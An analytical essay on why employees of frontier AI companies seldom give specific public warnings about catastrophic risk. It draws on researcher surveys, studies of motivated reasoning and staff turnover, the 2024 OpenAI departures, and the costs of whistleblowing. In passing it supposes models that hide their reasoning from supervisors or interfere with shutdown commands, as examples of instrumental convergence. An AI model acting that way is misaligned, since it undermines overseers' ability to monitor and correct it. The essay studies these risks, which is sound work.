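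AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who replied. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power had risen from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to put the median at 10%.

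The new survey's researchers think it probably under-represents people at frontier companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues the researchers drew names from. A method that finds experts through their papers will therefore miss more and more of the people closest to the most capable models. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and predate all the incidents of 2026.

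Survey estimates of the risk depend heavily on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who come to hear about existential risk have the opposite bias. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to attendees of such an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

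Estimates of the risk also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which different wordings changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events. Broader definitions of disaster give higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those outcomes included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

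A Cybernews poll from October 2026 is more recent but much smaller, with 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% not plausible at all. These figures show that concern is common among researchers, though they don't measure the actual risk. A company that employs many researchers therefore probably has enough people who take the danger seriously.

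### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers who are calm about AI may have considered the arguments for danger and rejected them, or they may never have encountered them. To find out which, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for five of the statements.

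| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
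| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, by 0.3 points. But there were at most 18 of them, and answers varied so widely across the whole sample that chance alone would produce a gap of about this size. They also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time, which counts against the idea that commercial interest makes researchers resent it. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far too large to attribute to chance.

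Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because these help achieve almost any goal. A third of respondents knew as little about the alignment problem.

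These results could equally mean that learning the arguments makes people worried or that worried people seek out the arguments. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge, which people presumably join because they already care about the subject. Unfamiliarity with the arguments could still matter inside a company, when someone has to recognise a result as dangerous. An engineer who has never come across instrumental convergence might see a model interfere with a shutdown command and record it as an ordinary bug.

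### Interviews with company staff

The best evidence about frontier companies specifically comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven who worked at frontier companies, four who used to, and nine academics. The interviews covered recursive self-improvement and whether it could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which the process speeds up with each generation of AI until it no longer needs people.

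Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many thought it would make every other risk worse, because dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner and regulators would have less time to react. We can't infer from this ranking how large they thought the risk was, because someone who considers all AI risks small can still name one as the most severe.

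The company researchers all took the scenario seriously and said they regularly discussed it with colleagues. One had been impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics were more doubtful that progress would be explosive, and several thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it.

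A scientist at a frontier company claimed that academics cannot talk about such things for fear of losing funding. This is one outsider's account, but a PhD student in the study also said that raising the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If they are right, talking about extreme danger hurts a person's standing more in some universities than in the companies that might cause it. One would expect the opposite if companies suppressed the whole topic, although it is easier to discuss an intelligence explosion with colleagues than to tell a manager that an upcoming release is unsafe.

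The study cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven declined or did not answer. They found ten of their 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. A single author developed the categories for sorting the answers, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify each transcript for the charts that compare groups. Even so, the contrast between companies and universities is so marked that it is hard to believe company researchers in general have never thought about catastrophe.

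### Whether insiders know better

Insiders may differ from outsiders because they have seen more. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that he had watched progress from the inside for years, and that the objections people once raised had "turned out to be false". Some evidence on the speed of progress supports him. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought, on average, that AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. By September 2026, people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The survey's milestone may be stricter than the newspaper's description, and some respondents worked in industry, but most respondents seem to have expected slower progress than has occurred.

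People who correctly predict how capable AI will become can still be wrong about whether it will be safe. Yampolskiy compares AI developers to experts on cement, whose knowledge of building materials does not tell them where to put the emergency exits. Company staff know how their models behave in tests today, but this only partly helps them judge the risk of extinction, which concerns systems that do not exist yet. How those systems behave will depend on how well people solve open problems and on what governments and competitors do.

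There is also little sign that inside access lowers people's estimates of the risk. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Two well-known people don't show what the average insider believes, but their concern weakens the argument that outsiders should defer to insiders because insiders are calm.

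Insiders are most plausibly silent because they know better when the concern is about a particular model. An employee who has read the full test results may know that an alarming rumour is false. If so, the company could often settle the matter by letting an outside evaluator read the same results. Until it does, the public can't tell whether a researcher who sees no problem is well informed or has persuaded herself that there isn't one.

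### Motivated reasoning

Economists have measured *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence more favourably when it supports what one wants to be true. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews a series of experiments on motivated reasoning. They and their colleagues had given pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they bargained over a settlement, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

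The students in each pair had read the same file and had a reason to be accurate, but those playing the motorcyclist guessed on average about $14,500 higher than those playing the driver. When the researchers asked what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, the gap was about $17,700. The other side never saw these answers, so the students had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

A follow-up experiment tested when the bias arises. When students learned which side they were on before reading the file, the two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The role therefore seems to bias people mainly by changing how they take in the evidence. In another version, requiring students to first list the weaknesses in their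 own case reduced the gap from about $21,800 to about $4,700.

Experience doesn't remove the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which neighbouring districts were comparable to their own. This was a factual question about places they knew well, and the answer matters in pay negotiations. Average teacher pay was about $700 a year higher in the districts the union presidents picked than in those the board presidents picked.

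Most people who work at a frontier company knew which side they were on before they read its internal safety evidence, so the experiments give good reason to expect some bias in how they read it. The experiments don't show how large that bias would be, because guessing a court award is very different from judging whether a model is deceptive. Shares worth millions might bias people much more than the few dollars at stake for a student, but the fear of dying in a catastrophe also gives them a strong motive to get the answer right.

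If the simplest version of this account were right, company researchers would give lower odds of catastrophe than academics do. The AI Impacts survey found no gap between the medians for industry and academia, and the interviews suggest that frontier-company staff may be more worried. The survey is a weak test because its estimates are so low. Someone whose unbiased estimate is 5% can lower it by at most five points.

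People who build AI may also want to believe that their work is important, and a technology that could end civilisation is important. They probably want to believe that their employer is handling it responsibly, since otherwise they would have to leave or live with a bad conscience. Someone with both wishes might talk freely about the dangers of AI and still see little wrong with their employer's next release. Staff who reason like this would issue general warnings and few specific ones, which roughly matches the public record.

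This account calls for caution, because if motivated reasoning explains both frightened and calm insiders, no survey of their fears can refute it. Outsiders have motives too. Yampolskiy quotes Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, because it's hard to feel capable when a machine may soon replace you. Academics might dismiss the prospect for that reason, or because they depend on grants, some of which come from AI companies.

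Coxon's comparison of his two former employers suggests that money alone doesn't decide what people believe. According to IBTimes Australia, he wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Staff at both companies have much to gain from their employer's success, so if his description is accurate, something else must explain the difference, such as whom each company hires and who leaves. It would also mean that a workforce can be fully aware of the danger and still keep building. His account is one man's impression, formed while he was deciding to resign.

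### The certainty trough

Within a company, a researcher who designs safety tests and an executive who reads a summary of them may reach different conclusions even if neither is greedy. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how this can happen in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance systems. The American military needed to know how close to its target a missile would land. Nobody could test a missile on its wartime route, so engineers estimated this from calculations and test flights elsewhere.

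These engineers knew which corrections they had estimated and which tests had gone badly, so they had some doubt about the figure. They passed it on to officers and officials who were committed to the missile programme but did not know how the figure had been produced, and who tended to trust it more than the engineers did. People further from the work, who distrusted the whole programme or preferred a rival weapon such as crewed bombers, had good reason to look for weaknesses, and their doubt was high again. Plotted against distance from the people who produced the figure, uncertainty starts high, falls among the committed users, and rises again among the opponents. MacKenzie called the dip the *certainty trough*. He meant it as a rough sketch of a pattern he had noticed, and had not measured anyone's confidence.

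Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist, examined the idea in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), using interviews and years of observation among climate modellers in the United States. She found that the people who built the models were not always the best judges of their flaws, although MacKenzie's idea implied they should be. A climate model is so large that each modeller builds one part and relies on colleagues for the rest, as a user would. Modellers had also spent years on their models and could slip into treating a simulation as the real atmosphere. Some atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations were better at spotting the models' errors.

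Lahsen's study shows that closeness to a technology can create attachment as well as doubt, though it doesn't show that the trough never occurs. It also shows that it matters exactly what each person helped to make. The companies that train frontier models divide the work at least as finely as climate modelers do. Someone who speeds up the training software is an insider, but she may know no more about the tests for deception than a customer who reads the published summary.

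The trough's predictions also depend on which claim people are judging. For the claim that a company's methods will keep its models under control, it predicts doubt among the people who work on those methods, more trust among executives and product staff, and doubt again among outside critics. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence fits this prediction, since alignment is his field. Pachocki's warning about monitoring fits less well, because it shows that at least one of OpenAI's senior leaders has heard about the engineers' doubts.

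On whether AI will soon automate AI research, the trough predicts that the people who build the systems will be more doubtful than committed users further away. Field and colleagues found that most of the frontier-company researchers they interviewed saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Several company researchers attributed their confidence to their own experience. We can't tell from the interviews whether they are right or whether they resemble Lahsen's modellers, who spent so long with their simulations that they lost some critical distance.

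Field's survey is weak evidence for the trough. Safety researchers were much less likely than people in industry to call catastrophic risks overstated, which fits the trough if the researchers count as makers of safety knowledge and the industry engineers as its users. But the worried people in his sample probably chose safety research because they were worried, and few of them may have worked on any company's models. A better test would sort one company's staff by what they do and ask each group how far it trusts the same safety result. If the trough exists there, doubt should be highest among those who produced the result and lower among those who decide on the release. Warnings would then have to start with the people who have the least power to act on them.

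### Honest disagreement

People can also look at the same evidence and disagree without any bias. Suppose two researchers learn that a model has hidden its reasoning from its supervisors. Both think this result is three times as likely if the company's approach is fundamentally unsafe as if it is sound. Before the result, one thought there was a 2% chance that the approach was unsafe, and the other thought 30%. Bayes' rule raises the first estimate to about 6% and the second to about 56%. The second researcher may want to stop the release while the first asks for another test, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

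Their starting points may depend on what they think AI is. Field found that his respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that a misbehaving system can always be switched off. Others saw future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The first group sees a strange test result as a defect, while the second sees it as an early sign of such drives. More such results might not quickly lead the groups to agree, because they disagree about what the results mean.

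Even people who agree about the odds can disagree about what to do. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from machines surpassing humans were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful, about 35% of respondents chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. Someone who accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe may want to go faster, perhaps because she expects AI to cure diseases. Another may stay at a frontier company because she thinks someone less careful would replace her.

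Honest disagreement explains why some insiders warn and others don't. It doesn't explain as well why public warnings from frontier companies are so often general, because people who honestly disagree about a particular model should sometimes do so in public, with reasons outsiders can check. It also can't explain why insiders who already think a release would be unsafe, such as the employees in Mills's report, stay silent.

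An experiment modelled on the one with the lawsuit could help separate bias from honest disagreement. Researchers would give the same file of safety results to staff from several frontier companies and to qualified outsiders. Half would learn at the start which company had built the model, and the other half only after recording how dangerous they thought it was. If a company's staff judged its model more leniently only when they knew whose it was, motivated reasoning would be the likely cause. If they were just as lenient without knowing, their training or experience would be a better explanation. The companies would have to agree to share the results, which would have to be obscure enough that staff could not guess whose model it was.

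## Who joins, who stays and who leaves

A company's staff can grow calmer about AI without anyone changing their mind, if worried people resign and less worried people take their jobs. This is *selection*, a change in a group's average views that comes from who joins and who leaves. It might explain why Coxon found different attitudes at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also affects warnings, because an employee who would have recognised a danger at the company cannot do so after leaving. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI lost worried staff in 2024, but much weaker evidence that frontier companies as a whole did, since some of those who left OpenAI went to Anthropic.

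### Attraction, selection and attrition

The best-known account of this process is *The People Make the Place* (1987), by the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider. In *People Management in Work Organizations*, Schneider (2020) restates the idea that what an organisation is depends on the people it attracts, selects and keeps. People apply to places that seem to suit them, managers hire applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. Psychologists call this the attraction-selection-attrition model. "Selection" in the model means only hiring, though in the broader sense it covers all three steps.

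A small difference in how fast people leave can change a workforce quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 50 employees who are worried about catastrophe and 50 who aren't. Each year 30% of the worried and 10% of the unworried leave, and the company hires nobody. After $n$ years the worried share is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.7^n}{50 \times 0.7^n + 50 \times 0.9^n}$$

After one year, 35 worried and 45 unworried people remain, so the worried share is 44%. After three years, about 17 and 36 remain, and the worried share is 32%.

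Real companies also hire. In the first year, 15 worried and 5 unworried people leave this one. If it replaces them all, 15 of the 20 recruits must be worried to keep the worried share of staff at half. More generally, if a fraction $h$ of recruits are worried, the worried share eventually settles at $h/(3-2h)$, where the number of worried recruits equals the number of worried leavers.

| Worried share of recruits | Worried share of staff after three years | Worried share in the long run |
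|---|---|---|
| No hiring | 32% | Falls towards zero |
| 25% | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 58% | 75% |

A company that hires equal numbers of worried and unworried people therefore ends up with three unworried employees for every worried one. It would have to strongly favor worried recruits to offset the difference in how quickly the two groups leave.

Growth weakens the effect of departures. If the company doubled to 200 people in the first year and half its recruits were worried, the worried share would be 47.5%, barely below where it started. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, so that year's hires may have changed its average views more than its departures did.

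### How well the model fits real organisations

Tests of the model have given mixed results. *Personality and organizations*, a 1998 study by Schneider, Smith and colleagues of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations, found that managers' personalities differed from one organisation to another. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European study, reported that the organisation accounted for 24% of the variation in the American scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. Its own sample of 2,745 managers in 165 organisations also showed differences between organisations, but a direct measure of how similar colleagues were found agreement of only 10–39%, lower than among managers from the same country. These findings are compatible because organisations can differ on average while each employs a wide variety of people.

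Studies of the separate steps have been less favourable. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people with job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in no other need the study measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked at who stayed and found no support for the prediction that staff become more alike. In *The People Make the Place Complicated*, Jackson and Chung (2008) argue that organisations face pressure towards variety as well as sameness. Variety can cause conflict and resignations, but researchers have linked it to better strategic decisions, which gives a company some reason to keep its dissenters.

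These studies mostly measured personality, but an employee who believes her AI company may help cause a catastrophe has more reason to quit than one who is merely introverted. Belief could therefore affect who leaves more than personality does, although nobody seems to have measured the effect of belief inside a frontier company.

In two experiments reported in *How Bad Apples Promote Bad Barrels* (Cialdini et al., 2019), participants who saw a group leader behave unethically were more likely to leave the group. Those who chose to stay with such a leader were more likely than the leavers to cheat the group in a later task. A survey of employees suggested that people wanted to leave because of distress. Continuing to build AI is not the same as cheating, and many employees think it is right. But the experiments show how a leader's conduct can drive away the people most likely to object to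 it, even if nobody plans to get rid of them.

Leaders may also shape a workforce by attracting people who resemble them. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) compared chief executives with 467 employees in 32 organisations and found that people in the same organisation tended to be alike. If staff come to resemble their leaders, a change in leadership could affect who joins for years afterwards. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days, and three board members who had focused on the safety of advanced AI left the board.

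### The departures from OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI lost many of the people it had hired to study the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By mid-May, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* had listed eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. The others were William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, Ryan Lowe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over alleged leaks.

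More people left OpenAI over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names the co-founder John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half within months. This is one critic's estimate, and he had left in April, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for information about the later departures. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record and said it welcomed rigorous debate about risk.

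Some of those who left gave reasons that fit the model well. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October after running into limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024).

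The reasons for other departures are less clear. Kokotajlo suspected that many colleagues shared his views, but he could not speak for all of them, and he described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI researcher claims the ChatGPT maker could be on the* says that staff left "for various reasons". Counting safety staff is difficult because OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May, and some of its members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Most seriously, the model holds only if worried people leave faster than their colleagues, and neither article gives a leaving rate for everybody else.

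The staff letter of November 2023 offers a rough substitute. About 95% of OpenAI's employees signed it, demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike appear not to have signed, although Leike separately called on the board to resign. If the eight leavers had been typical of the staff, we would expect fewer than one non-signer among them, but there appear to have been four.

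This suggests that people who were already at odds with most of their colleagues were more likely to leave. However, nearly 40 people, or 5% of the 770 employees, didn't sign, and the published accounts don't show how many of the other non-signers stayed. Signing was also an imperfect guide to people's views. Sutskever signed within days of voting to remove Altman, and Brundage signed early but left the following year.

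### Companies that hire worried people

Many worried employees who left one frontier company have joined another, so the industry has kept some of the people most likely to see danger. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Dario Amodei took his sister Daniela and a dozen other OpenAI employees with him in 2021 to found Anthropic. The split was partly about safety and partly personal, since Dario's conditions for staying included never again working with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024.

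When people move in this way, the industry keeps the same number of worried insiders, but they are spread less evenly across companies. Suppose two companies each have 50 worried and 50 unworried staff, and 15 worried people move from one to the other. The worried share falls to 41% at the company they left and rises to 57% at the company they joined. The 15 can no longer see their old employer's unreleased models, so if one of those models is dangerous, there may be fewer people around it who would object.

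*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that reducing large-scale AI risk was an important motive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were founded, but warns that profit may matter more as the financial stakes grow. Concern about risk still helps Anthropic recruit, since Amodei says that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices.

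Anthropic's job interviews may strengthen the effect. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that the company has asked applicants how they would feel if its stock became worthless. One anonymous applicant answered that he would be unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked this. If the question works, it should keep out people who would stay silent for money, though applicants can rehearse the right answer. It may also favour people so committed to the company's mission that they hesitate to damage the company.

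People who think nobody should build superintelligence will rarely apply to a frontier company that is trying to, but people who are equally afraid may apply if they think careful people should build it first. Suppose 500 of 1,000 qualified researchers are worried, and a frontier company hires the 100 worried and 100 unworried researchers who are willing to work there. Half of its staff are then worried, the same share as in the whole group, but the 400 worried researchers who were unwilling to work there are all outside the company.

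This would help explain why few current insiders call for a halt, even though people in industry and academia report similar fears in surveys. A company's employees could think catastrophe is as likely as the rest of the field does, even if almost none of them think the company should stop.

According to The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes better, yet he resigned after four months there. His job was to make models more capable, so a count of departing safety staff would not have included him.

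His reasons were also less specific than the headlines about his resignation suggested. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that growing pressure to win would lead companies to cut corners in overseeing their models. Selection can therefore remove someone who objects to a company's direction before he has a specific failure to report.

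### Leaving to speak or staying to influence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to try voice first. Exit and voice can both push managers to improve, but exit can also weaken voice when the people who leave are those who would have complained most.

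Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. Economists would normally expect competition to force an improvement. Hirschman argued that the railways had lost their most forceful critics, because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, and that the state covered the lost income. The managers therefore felt little pressure to improve.

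Leike may have been such a critic. When he resigned, his colleague Carroll Wainwright wrote that "no one pushed harder than he did" to make AGI safe, as quoted by Fortune (2024). Losing outspoken people can greatly reduce the chance that anyone reports a danger. Suppose a team of 30 has 14 outspoken members, who each have a 10% chance of reporting a given danger, and 16 others, who each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 83%. If the 14 outspoken members leave, that chance falls to about 28%, even though more than half the team remains.

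Rival employers make it easier for dissatisfied researchers to leave. Hirschman pointed out that competing firms with similar faults can keep exchanging dissatisfied customers, so no firm has to listen to them for long. Frontier companies could exchange researchers in the same way. An OpenAI employee who can take a similar job at Anthropic has less reason to spend months arguing with her managers. But the threat to leave also gives her complaints more force, particularly when she is hard to replace.

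People can also combine exit with voice by explaining publicly why they are leaving. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Sutskever, by contrast, left OpenAI and had not publicly criticised its approach to safety by January 2025 (Nolan, 2025). A public resignation draws attention that an internal memo cannot, but an employee can resign from a company only once, and what she knows about it soon goes out of date.

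The argument for staying is that a safety researcher who remains can see new test results, raise concerns informally with engineers, and keep a written record that might matter later. Her replacement might also be less careful. In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared deeply about its mission. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon urged researchers still at the companies to "call for different conditions". He did not ask them all to leave as he had. Hubinger backed Coxon but stayed, and wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", as Axios reported.

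Hirschman gives a further reason to stay. A customer who switches to a better brand no longer suffers from the old one, but an employee who fears that her company's AI could cause human extinction is still exposed to that risk after she resigns. She therefore has reason to keep whatever influence she has.

Hirschman also saw how this reasoning can trap people. Several officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, and each could tell himself that policy would be worse without him. Hirschman drew on former White House official James Thomson's account of how the administration tamed its dissenters. Colleagues gave the doubters a hearing, came to expect their objections and discounted them in advance. Johnson is said to have greeted one adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The worse the situation becomes, the more important it seems to stay,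 so people who reason this way may never find the right moment to leave.

Kokotajlo's experience supports both staying and leaving. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized" and he should have left earlier. The case for staying depends on influence that outsiders rarely see. An employee can check her own by writing down, before a release, which changes she is asking for and which refusal would make her resign. If she loses every argument for a year and keeps relaxing her conditions for staying, she probably has less influence than she thinks.

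### Selection among outside groups

Organisations that exist to reduce AI risk also select their staff, but in the opposite direction. They attract people who think the risk is high, and a researcher who comes to think it is negligible has good reason to leave. Suppose a nonprofit hires only people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. In a survey, all its staff would give at least 10% whether the true figure was 50% or one in a thousand, so their agreement would be no evidence about the risk.

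Discussion doesn't reliably correct this. In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent about eight weeks examining each other's arguments. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. If people change their minds this little, a group's conclusions depend heavily on who it recruits.

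Funding may reinforce the effect, because a few donors pay for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization has ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. *Politico* reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $660 million.

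Critics think funding linked to effective altruism distorts the debate. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the fear of AI overhyped. They thought researchers and organisations with this funding were promoting a focus on extinction that would lead to laws that stifle innovation. Their example was SB 1047, the California safety bill, which groups with ties to the movement had backed.

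Defenders of these groups can reply that donors fund the work because they are already worried, and that unlike AI companies they don't earn more when the public accepts their view. The AI Impacts surveys also found concern well beyond the groups these donors fund. These points answer the charge that donors invented the fear, but they don't remove the selection effect. Even a sincere donor, if he funds only people who share his worry, will hear mostly from people who agree with him.

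The donors' ties to AI companies could also discourage warnings. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the Future of Life Institute. A group that depends on such donors might exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still hold back criticism of a company its funders helped to start.

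Specific warnings partly avoid these problems, because sceptics can repeat the tests behind them, no matter who ran them first. A funder that wanted to know whether its grantees were right could pay sceptics to repeat their tests.

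## What speaking out costs an employee

An employee who recognises a danger and stays at the company risks almost nothing by signing a general warning that her employer has endorsed. A specific warning usually draws on test results or designs that she has promised to keep secret, so she can lose her job, her shares and her reputation in a small industry if she gives one. This helps explain why insiders rarely give specific warnings, even though general ones are common. Whistleblower laws offer only partial protection, because legislators wrote most of them for fraud and other crimes, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no broken rule.

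### The decision as an inequality

Let $p$ be the chance that an employee's warning leads to a change, and $v$ the value she places on that change. Let $c$ be what a clear conscience is worth to her, $q$ the chance that her employer punishes her, and $k$ what the punishment would cost. She has reason to speak if

$$pv + c > qk$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee holds $2 million in company shares. If she is punished for speaking out, she will lose the shares, and a reputation for disloyalty will reduce her pay by $300,000 a year for five years, for a total loss of $3.5 million. If she thinks punishment is 50% likely, her expected loss is $1.75 million. She would give up $5 million to stop a release she considers dangerous, but she thinks a warning has only a 5% chance of stopping it, so the expected benefit is $250,000. She will speak only if a clear conscience is worth more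 than $1.5 million to her.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Conscience must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.25m | $1.75m | $1.5m |
| The company cannot touch her shares | $0.25m | $0.75m | $0.5m |
| An anonymous channel cuts the chance of punishment to 10% | $0.25m | $0.35m | $0.1m |
| A regulator raises the chance of a change to 30% | $1.5m | $1.75m | $0.25m |
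| Her shares are safe and the regulator acts | $1.5m | $0.75m | Nothing |

The anonymous channel looks like the best single reform, but its benefit is easily lost. If only six people saw a test result, a manager can often guess who reported it. An investigator who can't ask the source questions may also drop the case, which makes the report less likely to change anything.

Reducing her own risk of death adds little to the benefit of speaking out. US agencies value each life saved at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules. At that rate, if stopping the release would cut her risk of death by one percentage point, stopping it would be worth about $130,000 to her, and a 5% chance of stopping it would be worth about $6,500. Nearly all the benefit of her warning goes to other people, so whether she speaks depends mainly on her conscience and how much she cares about them.

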